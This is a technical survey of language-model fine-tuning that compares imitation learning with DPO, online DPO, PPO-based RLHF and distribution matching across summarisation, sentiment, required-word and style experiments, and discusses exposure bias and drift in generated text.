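| Ordinary preferences between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each step of the rewriting | 1634 |

An Elo rating summarises the results of pairwise contests, and on the usual scale a lead of 169 points means winning about 73 per cent of them. The ratings rest on only 263 comparisons, so the interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Still, the result supports the claim that locating a fault is more useful than only stating a preference and takes little extra effort.

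The study by CH-Wang and colleagues gives less support to the idea that faults lie in single tokens. The highlighted passages averaged about 80 words, and different labellers rarely marked the same ones, although the researchers point out that nobody had asked them to mark every fault. Imitating the corrected texts did not help either. There were only 277 of them, and the model had written them all itself, so most of their tokens were already probable. The gains came from the contrast between a passage and its replacement, which plain imitation does not use. The researchers did not try the direct method of raising and lowering the probabilities of marked tokens.

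### Two uses of the same preferences

Most developers who want better summaries or answers have only pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a pass-or-fail test or marks on tokens. They can train the policy directly on the pairs with DPO, or train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score new outputs from the policy. It is not obvious why the second method should ever be better, since all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the pairs, and sampling more outputs adds no new human judgements.

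Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on preference pairs gives the same result as fitting a reward model to the pairs and then using reinforcement learning. Any policy can serve as a reward model, with the log-probability it assigns to a text as the reward. If the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies define, then finding the reward model that best fits the pairs is the same problem as finding the policy that best fits them, because both searches minimise the same loss over the same set of functions.

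If reinforcement learning maximises the fitted reward r with a bonus for varied outputs in place of the KL penalty, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r). Since r is the logarithm of the text's probability under the directly fitted policy, exp(r) is that probability, and reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct training. With a KL penalty, the same reasoning makes RLHF equivalent to DPO, provided that the available policies include the best ones. The proof assumes perfect optimisation but holds for any number of pairs.

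Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each reference text as preferred and a fresh sample from the policy as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this method, the rejected samples have no effect on the average update. They act like a constant reward, whose contributions cancel for the same reason that a baseline's do. The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary imitation, so the sampling provides no benefit.

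The experimental results did not match the theory. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human preference pairs. Both the policy and the reward model started from the same imitation-trained network and learned from the same pairs. For the longer route, the researchers used online DPO, sampling 25 summaries of each post, ranking them with the reward model and training the policy on the best and the worst as a new pair. The loss and the training settings were the same as for ordinary, offline DPO, so only the data differed. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports the following win rates, each from three training runs.

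| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With equal numbers of updates, online DPO beats offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. In the smaller model, following offline DPO with a round of online training does 7 points better than following it with a second offline pass. In experiments that varied the amount of preference data, the gap was larger and roughly constant, at 10 to 12 points. GPT-4o's preferences probably don't fully explain online DPO's advantage, because the extra online round also improved the objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

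Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the gap. One is that feedback on the policy's own outputs is especially valuable. They reply that this feedback adds no new information because it comes from a reward model trained on the old pairs, though this does not explain the better results either. Another is that offline training fails to keep the policy close to its starting point. That may contribute, but the gap appeared even though both methods used the same penalty for moving away from that point.

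Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent, which suggests that extra samples do not help simply by making the optimisation easier. The researchers also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data, by replacing the human pairs with a narrower set sampled from a single policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online training still raised the win rate from 56.8 per cent after offline DPO to 65.2 per cent.

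Reward models generalised better to unfamiliar texts, which is the last explanation, but they also did better on familiar ones. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the separate reward model of 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.593 for the likelihood it gave to the human choices, and a policy also used as a reward model scored 0.567. The DPO version, which also measures the policy's probabilities relative to the starting model's, scored 0.526. This leaves the question of why a network of the same size, trained on the same pairs, learns preferences better when it does not also have to be a policy.

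### Searching among policies that suit a simple judge

Their answer relies on the generation-verification gap, the extent to which judging an output is simpler than producing a good one. To learn to judge routes through a maze, a network needs to see a few examples in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to one that fails to, whereas to walk the maze it must learn which way to turn at every junction. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find.

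The reward model is as large as the policy in these experiments, so its size alone gives it no advantage. The proposed explanation is that neural networks of any size tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If human preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model learns something close to it, and reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that is best under that rule. The procedure therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline DPO has to search among all policies and needs more data to find a good one.

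Swamy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also prove that, under suitable assumptions, RLHF with simple reward models gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are optimal under such reward models. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction directly. On this account, reinforcement learning is useful because it turns a simple rule into the complicated behaviour that satisfies it, and it adds no information about people's preferences beyond what the reward model already contains.

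Some direct evidence suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Researchers sampled up to 25 summaries and kept the one that a reward model preferred. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose about as well as one of the policy's own size. Larger reward models did not help the small policy either, whereas a larger policy clearly wrote better summaries. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited preference data, because enough pairs would determine what the policy should do in every situation, but the available data fell well short of that.

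### Two tasks without the gap

A more specific prediction is that online training should have no advantage when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create that situation in two ways.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* first tested very short outputs. If a policy writes only one token, it has no later choices to plan for, so a direct formula turns the rewards of all possible outputs into the best policy's probabilities. In the token formula above, the chance of passing after the final token is 1 or 0. The experiment came close to this case by using two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs because no human preferences existed for the task. The win rate was 6.3 per cent for imitation alone, 21.9 per cent for offline DPO and 23.2 per cent after a further round of online DPO. That extra round added 1.3 points,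 compared with 9.6 for full summaries.

The low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, so the small gain is not a ceiling effect. But the task differed from the original in both its length and the source of its pairs, which came from a much stronger model instead of from earlier policies. The change of source alone could affect how much each method learns.

The other test kept the summaries at full length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. Online training had no advantage in this test. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a round of online DPO left the score at 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly to 0.358.

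ROUGE-L is a complicated reward for a model to learn, even though a short program can compute it. The program compares the candidate summary with a human-written one, which the reward model doesn't receive. The reward model's only inputs are the post and the candidate, so to predict the score it would in effect need a table of all the reference summaries. A network with that table could also produce high-scoring summaries by copying them, so judging is as hard as writing here, and the best policy follows directly from the reward.

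A target can be simple to imitate even when its reward is complicated. Reproducing a person's summary is simple in the sense that the reference texts show it fully, and imitation trains a model to do exactly that, but it is extremely complicated for a reward model to learn. Rhyme is the opposite case, because the rule takes one sentence to state but the policy has to plan a line ahead. Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on how much simpler the reward is than the policy. If so, a very simple reward can be a reason to use reinforcement learning.

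All these experiments compare offline with online DPO, both of which use preferences. Neither method is imitation or PPO, so the win rates do not show how imitation would fare against PPO on an equal budget. The imitation-only rows in the table come from models that were not trained on the preference pairs.

*Aletheia* (2026) makes a comparison closer to standard reinforcement learning. It trains models to judge computer code and tests how well they pick the best of several candidates. GRPO beats offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 6.65 at 14 billion. Much of the difference at the smallest size arises because the small models trained offline often degenerated and gave verdicts that a program could not read, which has little to do with the generation-verification gap. The difference among larger models is harder to dismiss, though it is about as large as the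 one between the two kinds of DPO on summaries.

### What a policy has to learn besides the reward

Swamy and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of policies that double as reward models to such a network having to learn something as complicated as generating good texts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes this part of their explanation, arguing that learning to verify does not require learning to generate. It proves that a policy can rank right answers above wrong ones even if its probability of producing a right answer has grown by no more than a constant factor.

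Suppose training raises the probability of a correct solution from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves the probabilities of wrong solutions about the same. DPO scores each text by β log(π/ρ), so the correct solution now scores about 2.3β higher than the wrong ones, enough to distinguish it from them. But the network will still almost never write it. The paper also studies a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It trains both kinds of reward model, based on a one-billion-parameter Pythia network, to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a graph exactly once.

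This weakens the explanation, but the separate reward models did predict preferences better, and that still needs explaining. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes more precisely what the policy has to learn. A reward model only has to score a finished text, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so at every step it must also reflect how well the text is likely to turn out if the starting model continues it. This extends the chance of passing in the rhyme example to graded rewards. Because the token probabilities also depend on the starting model's habits, they can depend on a great many features even when the reward depends on only a few.

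Shi and colleagues analyse this for a task with a two-token output. Let d be the number of features, k the number that affect the reward, and n the number of preference pairs. The reward model's error can fall to about k log d / n, while DPO's error in recovering the same reward cannot fall below about d / n. They cite evidence that between 4 and 8 per cent of features matter in a real reward model. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the two expressions are 345/n and 1,000/n, a factor of about three if the unknown constants are equal. The reward model's figure assumes a method that takes a lot of computation at scale, and the guarantee for a practical method is considerably weaker. In small experiments with GPT-2 on preferences about safety and quality, separate reward models outperformed DPO as the number of pairs shrank from 9,000 to 1,000.

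With unlimited data, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent its target. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF finds the best policy the model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. Online DPO cannot always fix this. Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as an example, arguing that the policy was too weak for further rounds to help. Swamy and colleagues instead attribute the result to a reward as complicated as the policy. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and training a larger policy on the same reward would help distinguish them.

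DPO does better than RLHF when the policy is capable enough but the reward model is not, because RLHF optimises for a flawed reward while DPO learns directly from the preferences. Shi and colleagues produced both outcomes with the same GPT-2 model. RLHF did better when they gave it a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model.

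## Experiments on simple targets: sentiment, required words and style

Sentiment is an obvious test of the claim that imitation suits simple targets, because language models already write many positive sentences, people recognise them easily, and the web has many positive reviews to copy. A fair test trains the same starting model towards the same property with both imitation and reinforcement learning. It must also measure more than that property, since a model that answered every prompt with "Great film!" would get a perfect sentiment score. The older tests date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used versions of GPT-2, which is much smaller than today's models.

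### Happy and descriptive stories

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of books, for 24 tokens in a particular style. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. The team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then used it to fine-tune the language model with PPO. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the starting model's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. Using four times as many labels made no visible difference. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to one trained on 20,000 in 48 per cent of cases for happiness and 47 per cent for descriptiveness.

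These win rates do not show how imitation would have done, because neither task had an imitation baseline. The team fine-tuned the starting model by imitation on all of BookCorpus, not only its cheerful passages. The paper also reports a 77 per cent win rate against "fine-tuning to a supervised sentiment network". Despite the name, that model was also trained with PPO, using a reward from a classifier of Amazon product reviews. The 77 per cent therefore compares two rewards, and it suggests that the tone of a positive product review is a poor guide to the tone of a happy story.

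The labels could have supplied a baseline, since each choice left a winning continuation to copy. It would have been a weak one, for a reason that matters in later experiments too. The best of a few samples is not very different from an ordinary sample. If there are no ties, a policy that perfectly imitates the best of n samples has a KL divergence from the original model of

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 for n = 4. Ziegler and colleagues let PPO move to a divergence of 10 for happiness and 6 for descriptiveness. To get as far as 10 by filtering, they would have had to keep about one sample in 22,000. Happy passages from real books would have made much better reference texts, because they do not depend on what the model already tends to write.

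A smaller experiment in the same paper compares PPO with the best possible policy at each divergence from the starting model, which had 124 million parameters. The researchers used the review classifier as the true reward. They estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and giving more weight to those with higher rewards. After two million episodes, PPO's reward was still clearly below this optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate needed more samples than was practical, while PPO's reward kept rising. Reweighting the starting model's samples therefore gave a better policy than PPO for a small change of style, but it could not take the model far from its starting point.

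### Film reviews

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, did include imitation of texts with the wanted property. They gave a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters up to 64 tokens of an IMDb film review and had it write 48 more, as positive as possible even if the review started out negative. They trained the imitation model only on positive reviews, and the PPO model with a reward from a sentiment classifier trained on labelled reviews. The table gives averages over five training runs. Perplexity is lower when GPT-2 assigns the text a higher probability, so it measures how natural the text is by GPT-2's standards. The last column measures variety by counting the word pairs that occur only once in all the output.

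| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| Imitation of positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 51,151 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| Imitation, then PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.626 | 35.0 | 50,522 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than imitation on this simple target. With a KL penalty, it lost little of the starting model's variety, about 5 per cent at the looser setting. Without the penalty, the score rose much further, but the text lost a third of that variety and became less natural. The policy had learned to insert stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about.

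The perplexity column slightly disadvantages imitation because GPT-2 is used to compute it. A policy that stays close to GPT-2 scores well, while one that learns to write like human reviewers may not. Ramamurthy and colleagues also asked people to rate 100 continuations from each model. For positive sentiment, penalised PPO scored 3.58 and imitation 3.43, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). For coherence, penalised PPO scored 3.46 and imitation 3.51. Unpenalised PPO was clearly more positive (4.36) and less coherent (3.16) than both. The raters often disagreed, which makes small differences hard to detect. The paper's summary counts the human ratings on this task as a win for reinforcement learning over imitation, but for PPO this is true only of the unpenalised version, which wrote less coherent text.

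Imitation gained little even though all its reference texts were positive, probably because positive reviews usually start positively. The references therefore rarely showed how to turn a complaint into praise, as a negative opening requires. PPO could practise on negative openings and receive a score for each attempt. A shortage of data does not explain imitation's small gain, since increasing the number of reviews from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the score only from 0.531 to 0.539.

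Ramamurthy and colleagues found that PPO with a classifier trained on only 2,000 labelled reviews still scored 0.598, well above the score from imitating 10,000 positive reviews. Labelling a review also takes much less work than writing one, but that advantage is smaller when, as here, thousands of suitable texts already exist.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, used the same film reviews to compare DPO with PPO and with Preferred-FT, a baseline that imitates preferred text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews until it stopped improving, then generated pairs of continuations and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive one in each pair as preferred. Over 22 training runs, they recorded the average reward and the divergence from the starting model every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence. It beat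 PPO even when PPO received the classifier's true scores instead of a reward model's estimates.

DPO, which does not use reinforcement learning, did best on this simple target, as measured by the objective that PPO optimises. But DPO is not plain imitation, because it also lowers the probability of the rejected texts. Preferred-FT had little room to improve. Each text it imitates is only the better of two samples, so by the formula above the ideal result has a divergence of just 0.19. If half of the model's continuations are positive, a quarter of the preferred texts are still negative and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. A stronger baseline could have imitated only the texts that the same classifier rated clearly positive. The experiment also has no measure of fluency or variety apart from the divergence.

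### Required words

A required word is an even simpler target, since a one-line program can check for it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, ran 17 tests in which GPT-2 wrote short texts without a prompt. Nine tests required a particular word. Before training, these words ranged in frequency from "US", in 7 of every 1,000 samples, to "amusing", in 6 of every 100,000. Four tests accepted any word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four required text that a classifier gave a label such as "very positive".

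The simplest method, REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for each text that passed, soon reached its highest pass rate, but its texts became repetitive strings like "High quality performance high quality performance product". PPO with a KL penalty produced proper sentences but with very little variety. In the "very positive" test, two sentences made up 80 per cent of 10,000 samples. The more common one was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

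Khalifa and colleagues' own method aims at the conditioned model, which keeps the starting model's passing texts in their original proportions. It samples a text y from a policy q and, if the text passes, makes the update

( ρ(y) / q(y) ) × ∇ log π(y)

where ρ is again the starting model. A text that fails produces no update. At first q is the starting model, so the ratio is 1 and the method is simply imitation of filtered samples. Whenever the trained policy gets closer to the target than q is, it takes over as q, and passing texts become more common among the samples.

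The ratio prevents collapse. Suppose two sentences both pass and were equally likely under the starting model, but the policy now generates one of them ten times as often as the other. REINFORCE gives every sample of either sentence the same weight, so the more frequent sentence gets further ahead. With the ratio, each sample of the more frequent sentence counts a tenth as much, so the two sentences are reinforced equally overall.

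Averaged over the 17 tests, PPO ended with a slightly higher pass rate than distribution matching, which was still improving after 30,000 steps but had not reached 100 per cent. Distribution matching was much more stable and stayed closer to GPT-2. Reinforcement learning again scored higher but wrote less varied texts, this time despite a KL penalty. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) later found that distribution matching can also suffer from noisy gradients. Subtracting a baseline, as policy gradient methods do, made it more stable and better at meeting the constraints.

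In a side experiment, Khalifa and colleagues separated the effect of sampling from the effect of maximising a reward. They compared their usual method, which samples from the improving policy, with a version that kept q fixed at the starting model, which amounts to imitating filtered samples. The fixed version learned far more slowly, and the gap was wider for rarer words. Both versions had the same target and neither tried to maximise a reward, so the faster learning came from sampling from the improving policy. This advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore available without its tendency to collapse.

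Khalifa and colleagues also tried ordinary imitation. They drew a million samples from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They trained the model on most of these and stopped when the loss on the held-out texts was lowest. Only 56 per cent of its outputs then contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising the training texts. They report that distribution matching did better. They say a much larger training set might have closed the gap, but doubt that GPT-2 can easily learn that a word must appear somewhere in a text.

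The token formula for the conditioned model suggests why this rule is hard to copy. When a text is about to end without the word, the next token has to be "amazing", however badly it fits. In nearly all the reference texts, the word has already appeared in a natural place, so they give the model little help with the cases where it is likely to fail. A policy trained on a reward can avoid the problem by using the word early in a few safe sentences, which raises the pass rate but makes the texts less varied.

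Some simple targets describe a whole collection of texts. Khalifa and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model that wrote about women in only about 7 per cent of its biographies, and set a target of 50 per cent. Distribution matching raised the share to about 36 per cent. An ordinary reward cannot express this target, because it scores one biography at a time and the balance is a property of the whole set. Imitation seems the natural choice here, since the model could be trained on reference biographies, half of them about women, but Khalifa and colleagues did not test this.

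Ramamurthy and colleagues found that imitation clearly beat PPO on CommonGen, a task that gives the model a few words and asks for a sensible sentence containing all of them. The model was T5-base, with 220 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, it used 91 per cent of the required words. Imitating human sentences raised this to 94.5 per cent, while PPO alone lowered it to between 69 and 89 per cent, depending on which of six rewards it trained on. Even when PPO's reward was METEOR, a measure of overlap with human sentences, it scored 0.220 on that measure, while imitation scored 0.321.

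All six rewards measured similarity to human sentences rather than counting required words directly, and training to increase them led the policies to repeat the prompt. Neither a repetition penalty nor the KL penalty solved the problem. The KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that could not do the task. When PPO started from the imitation-trained model instead, the policy used up to 97.7 per cent of the required words, and sentence quality stayed about the same.

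The difference between the film review and CommonGen results fits the calculations about pass rates. GPT-2 already continued reviews in a positive tone about half the time, so PPO had many successes to reinforce, whereas T5 wrote few acceptable CommonGen sentences before training. Ramamurthy and colleagues found the same pattern across their benchmark: imitation did best on the tasks where the untrained model was worst.

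### Recent tests of style and simple rules

Reinforcement learning's largest win on a simple rule comes from *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), although the outputs are images. Image generators often give several people the same face. The paper trains the generator Flux-Dev with a form of GRPO that rewards distinct faces and good pictures. In the imitation baseline, the generator produces a group of images for each prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. Both methods use the same prompts, ordered by difficulty in the same way.

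| | Imitation of the best sample | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct faces | 73.0% | 98.6% |
| Predicted human preference | 31.0 | 33.4 |
| Training time | 33 hours | 13 hours |

Reinforcement learning followed the rule more often, made images that scored higher for quality and took less than half the time. It also did not lose variety in the respect measured here, because part of the reward penalised faces that recurred across a group of images. As with the biographies, this kind of variety is a property of a collection. GRPO could teach it because its reward took the whole group into account, whereas imitating one image at a time cannot.

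The result counts against imitating a model's own best outputs, which is a limited kind of imitation. The baseline trained only on the best image in each group the model generated, while GRPO also learned from the lower-scoring images. Imitating photographs of varied people might have worked better.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on the same 100,000 example answers, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that resembled the examples in meaning. A separate network converted each output and its reference into vectors, and the reward measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. The model could therefore choose its own wording. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters won 26.3 per cent of comparisons after reinforcement learning and 21.0 per cent after imitation.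 Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised this to 30.7 per cent.

Good answers to open-ended requests are not a simple target, but the experiment is relevant because it shows what copying can cost. MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, was not part of the training. These are the scores after training on one of the two collections of answers, with the smaller of the two scoring networks for reinforcement learning:

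| Model | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 33.0 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 58.1 |

Imitation lowered the score of every model, and reinforcement learning left all three almost unchanged. Some of the damage may come from the learning rate, which was 30 times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning on Llama, the model that lost the most, and 10 times as high on the Qwen models. Wang and colleagues also used different software for the two methods. They describe imitation as more efficient and stable, and say reinforcement learning uses more compute but often gives better results if the reward is well designed.

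A model can learn a simple tone from very few examples. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and two small OpenAI models to give answers that sound natural when spoken aloud. They used synthetic examples made from Wikipedia. Even with only 100 examples, fine-tuning worked better than an instruction in the prompt, and a comparison of meanings found no loss of content. The study compares imitation with prompting, not reinforcement learning, but its results leave little reason to build a reward for this target.

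Imitation can also teach a model a rule for matching its style to the user, not just one fixed style, provided that the training conversations show the rule applied to many kinds of user. *PersonaFactory* (2026) fine-tunes models on conversations in which invented personas write in their own styles. The trained models adapted to a user's formality and use of emoji far more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, and the study's judge clearly preferred them. The evidence is thin, with one training run per condition, a single judge and no check on the models' other abilities.

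### The claim that survives

Imitation sometimes scores lower than other methods even when the target is simple. Methods that trained on a reward scored higher than imitation on the sentiment of film reviews and on distinct faces, and distribution matching beat it at including the word "amazing". Imitation won at CommonGen, where the target was easy to state but the starting model was bad at the task.

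The evidence suggests that imitation is enough, and usually cheaper, when the reference texts demonstrate the target behavior in the situations the model will face. A hundred examples are enough to teach a conversational tone, because every answer shows the tone throughout. Positive film reviews don't prepare a model to continue negative openings positively, even though positive sentiment is no harder to describe than a conversational tone. Before training, a developer can check whether the references include hard cases, such as reviews that open negatively and turn positive.

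When the references are inadequate, the developer can use methods other than PPO. DPO, which learned from rejected texts, and distribution matching, which sampled from the improving policy, both achieved a better trade-off than PPO between meeting the target and staying close to the starting model. Maximising a reward makes most sense when near-perfect compliance matters more than variety, or when the reward can measure the variety the developer wants to keep.

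## What imitation cannot teach

A developer can overcome some limits of imitation by collecting more examples, such as gloomy reviews that end cheerfully. Other limits remain however much text the developer collects, because they come from the people who wrote it or from the loss function.

### The average of the writers

Imitation reproduces the faults of the reference texts along with their merits. If 30 per cent of the reference solutions contain an arithmetic slip, 30 per cent of a perfect imitator's solutions will too, and training on more texts from the same writers won't change that. On any measure of quality, a perfect imitator's average score equals the average score of its reference texts, so it scores lower than the best of the writers who produced them.

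Developers can filter out faulty solutions before training, but filtering requires a judge, which could also supply a reward. Filtered imitation works well as long as enough good solutions remain.

Even without a judge, an imitator can be more accurate than the writers it learned from if those writers make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of writers answer a question correctly and the rest give dozens of different wrong answers. A perfect imitator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, which is higher than the probability of any other answer. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gets the question right every time. But if 60 per cent of the writers believe the same myth, it repeats the myth every time.

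Reference texts also show only what to do. In an essay on why chatbots need RLHF, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) borrows an argument from learning theory that a careless teacher who leaves out important examples can mislead a pupil who only watches, but not one who can try an answer and hear that it is wrong. This is a worst-case argument. In practice, raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others, so a model also learns to avoid whatever its reference texts consistently leave out. But the texts don't show which omissions matter. If none of the reference letters mentions a competitor, there may be a rule against mentioning competitors, or the subject may never have come up.

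### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During imitation training, the model predicts each token from preceding text that someone else wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so one mistake can put it in a situation that the reference texts never covered. Stiennon and colleagues gave this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one of their reasons for moving beyond the supervised loss.

In the classic result from robotics, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a policy that errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of its own, so its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. One mistake can lead to more because it can put the policy in a situation missing from the expert's demonstrations. For example, a self-driving car that drifts towards the verge sees the road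 from an angle that isn't in recordings of careful drivers.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example that shows this quadratic growth. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − ( 1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1) ) / (4ε)

The formula fits a model that must carry a "yes" or "no" from each token to the next and flips it by accident with probability ε. After one flip, every token is wrong until another flip corrects it. With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

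| Length in tokens | Expected mistakes if errors did not spread | Expected mistakes when they do | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the mistakes by more than 80. The growth then slows, because even a random "yes" or "no" is right half the time.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains on these corrections together with the earlier data. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a small, fixed loss in performance, the expected total loss from the policy's mistakes grows only in proportion to T. DAgger doesn't use a reward, so exposure bias alone is a reason to train on the policy's own outputs but not to use reinforcement learning. The method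 is laborious because someone has to correct the model's half-written texts repeatedly, unless a stronger model can do it.

### When the error does not grow

Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that ordinary imitation can avoid this growth without any corrections, provided that it uses the log loss, which is the standard loss for language models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for text. Let N be the number of candidate models that training chooses among, n the number of reference texts and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If each whole text gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the trained model's average score falls short of the reference texts' average by at most

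√( 2 log(N/δ) / n )

This expression does not include text length. Ross and Bagnell's bound treats ε as fixed regardless of task length, but the imitation loss adds up over the whole text. In the yes-or-no example, an ε of 0.001 adds 0.001 to the loss at each token but 1.0 over a thousand tokens, which is easy to detect in training. If the model uses the same parameters at every position, longer texts provide more evidence of its errors, and ε shrinks.

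The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates matches the distribution of the reference texts exactly and training finds the best candidate. It is useful only if the set of candidates is small enough for the amount of data. The thirteen-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues stores 208 bits, so it has at most 2²⁰⁸ settings. With 100,000 reference texts, the formula limits the shortfall to about 5.5 points out of 100, with 99 per cent confidence. But so few settings are very unlikely to include one that produces exactly the same distribution as the reference texts. A network with billions of free parameters is more likely to include one, but the formula then gives a limit far above 100 points.

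Rohatgi and colleagues study next-token training when no candidate model matches the target distribution. They measure error as the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole texts, and show that the trained model's error can be about T times that of the best candidate, where T is the text length in tokens. If the best candidate's error is 0.0001, the trained model's could be about 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, any loss that adds up token by token has this weakness, even if an expert labels the model's own outputs. Another procedure provably avoids this growth, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. Imitation is therefore riskiest when a small model copies a much better writer.

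### Measured drift

Language models drift when they continue their own text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen, et al., 2019) compared a model's uncertainty about real text with its uncertainty about text it had generated. GPT-2's predictions for real web text were about as uncertain as a choice among 23.7 equally likely words at each step. On its own long outputs, the figure rose to 61.2. A perfect model would show no difference, because its outputs would have the same distribution as real text.

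Larger models have not removed the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) ran the same kind of test on pretrained models from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. At the rate typical of such text, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. On code, the same reduction would take about two thousand times as much. The paper's explanation is that a model occasionally writes a token it saw only once in training and then predicts poorly what comes next. Ordinary prose contains more of these rare tokens than code does, and more data always brings in new ones.

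The effect also appears in tasks with many turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors when its earlier errors are still in its context. Deleting older turns helped, but asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises this work, the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears in thinking mode, when the model reasons at length before it answers. Writing out the reasoning may therefore provide some of the correction that DAgger gets from an expert.

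### Energy-based fine-tuning

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), at Harvard and elsewhere, present a training method designed to address this drift. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by imitation on programming solutions and compared its outputs with the references. The mismatch grew with the length of the output. In their blog post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), they call this a "genuine calibration failure", but in the paper they say more carefully that part of the growth would occur even in a perfect model, because longer texts vary more.

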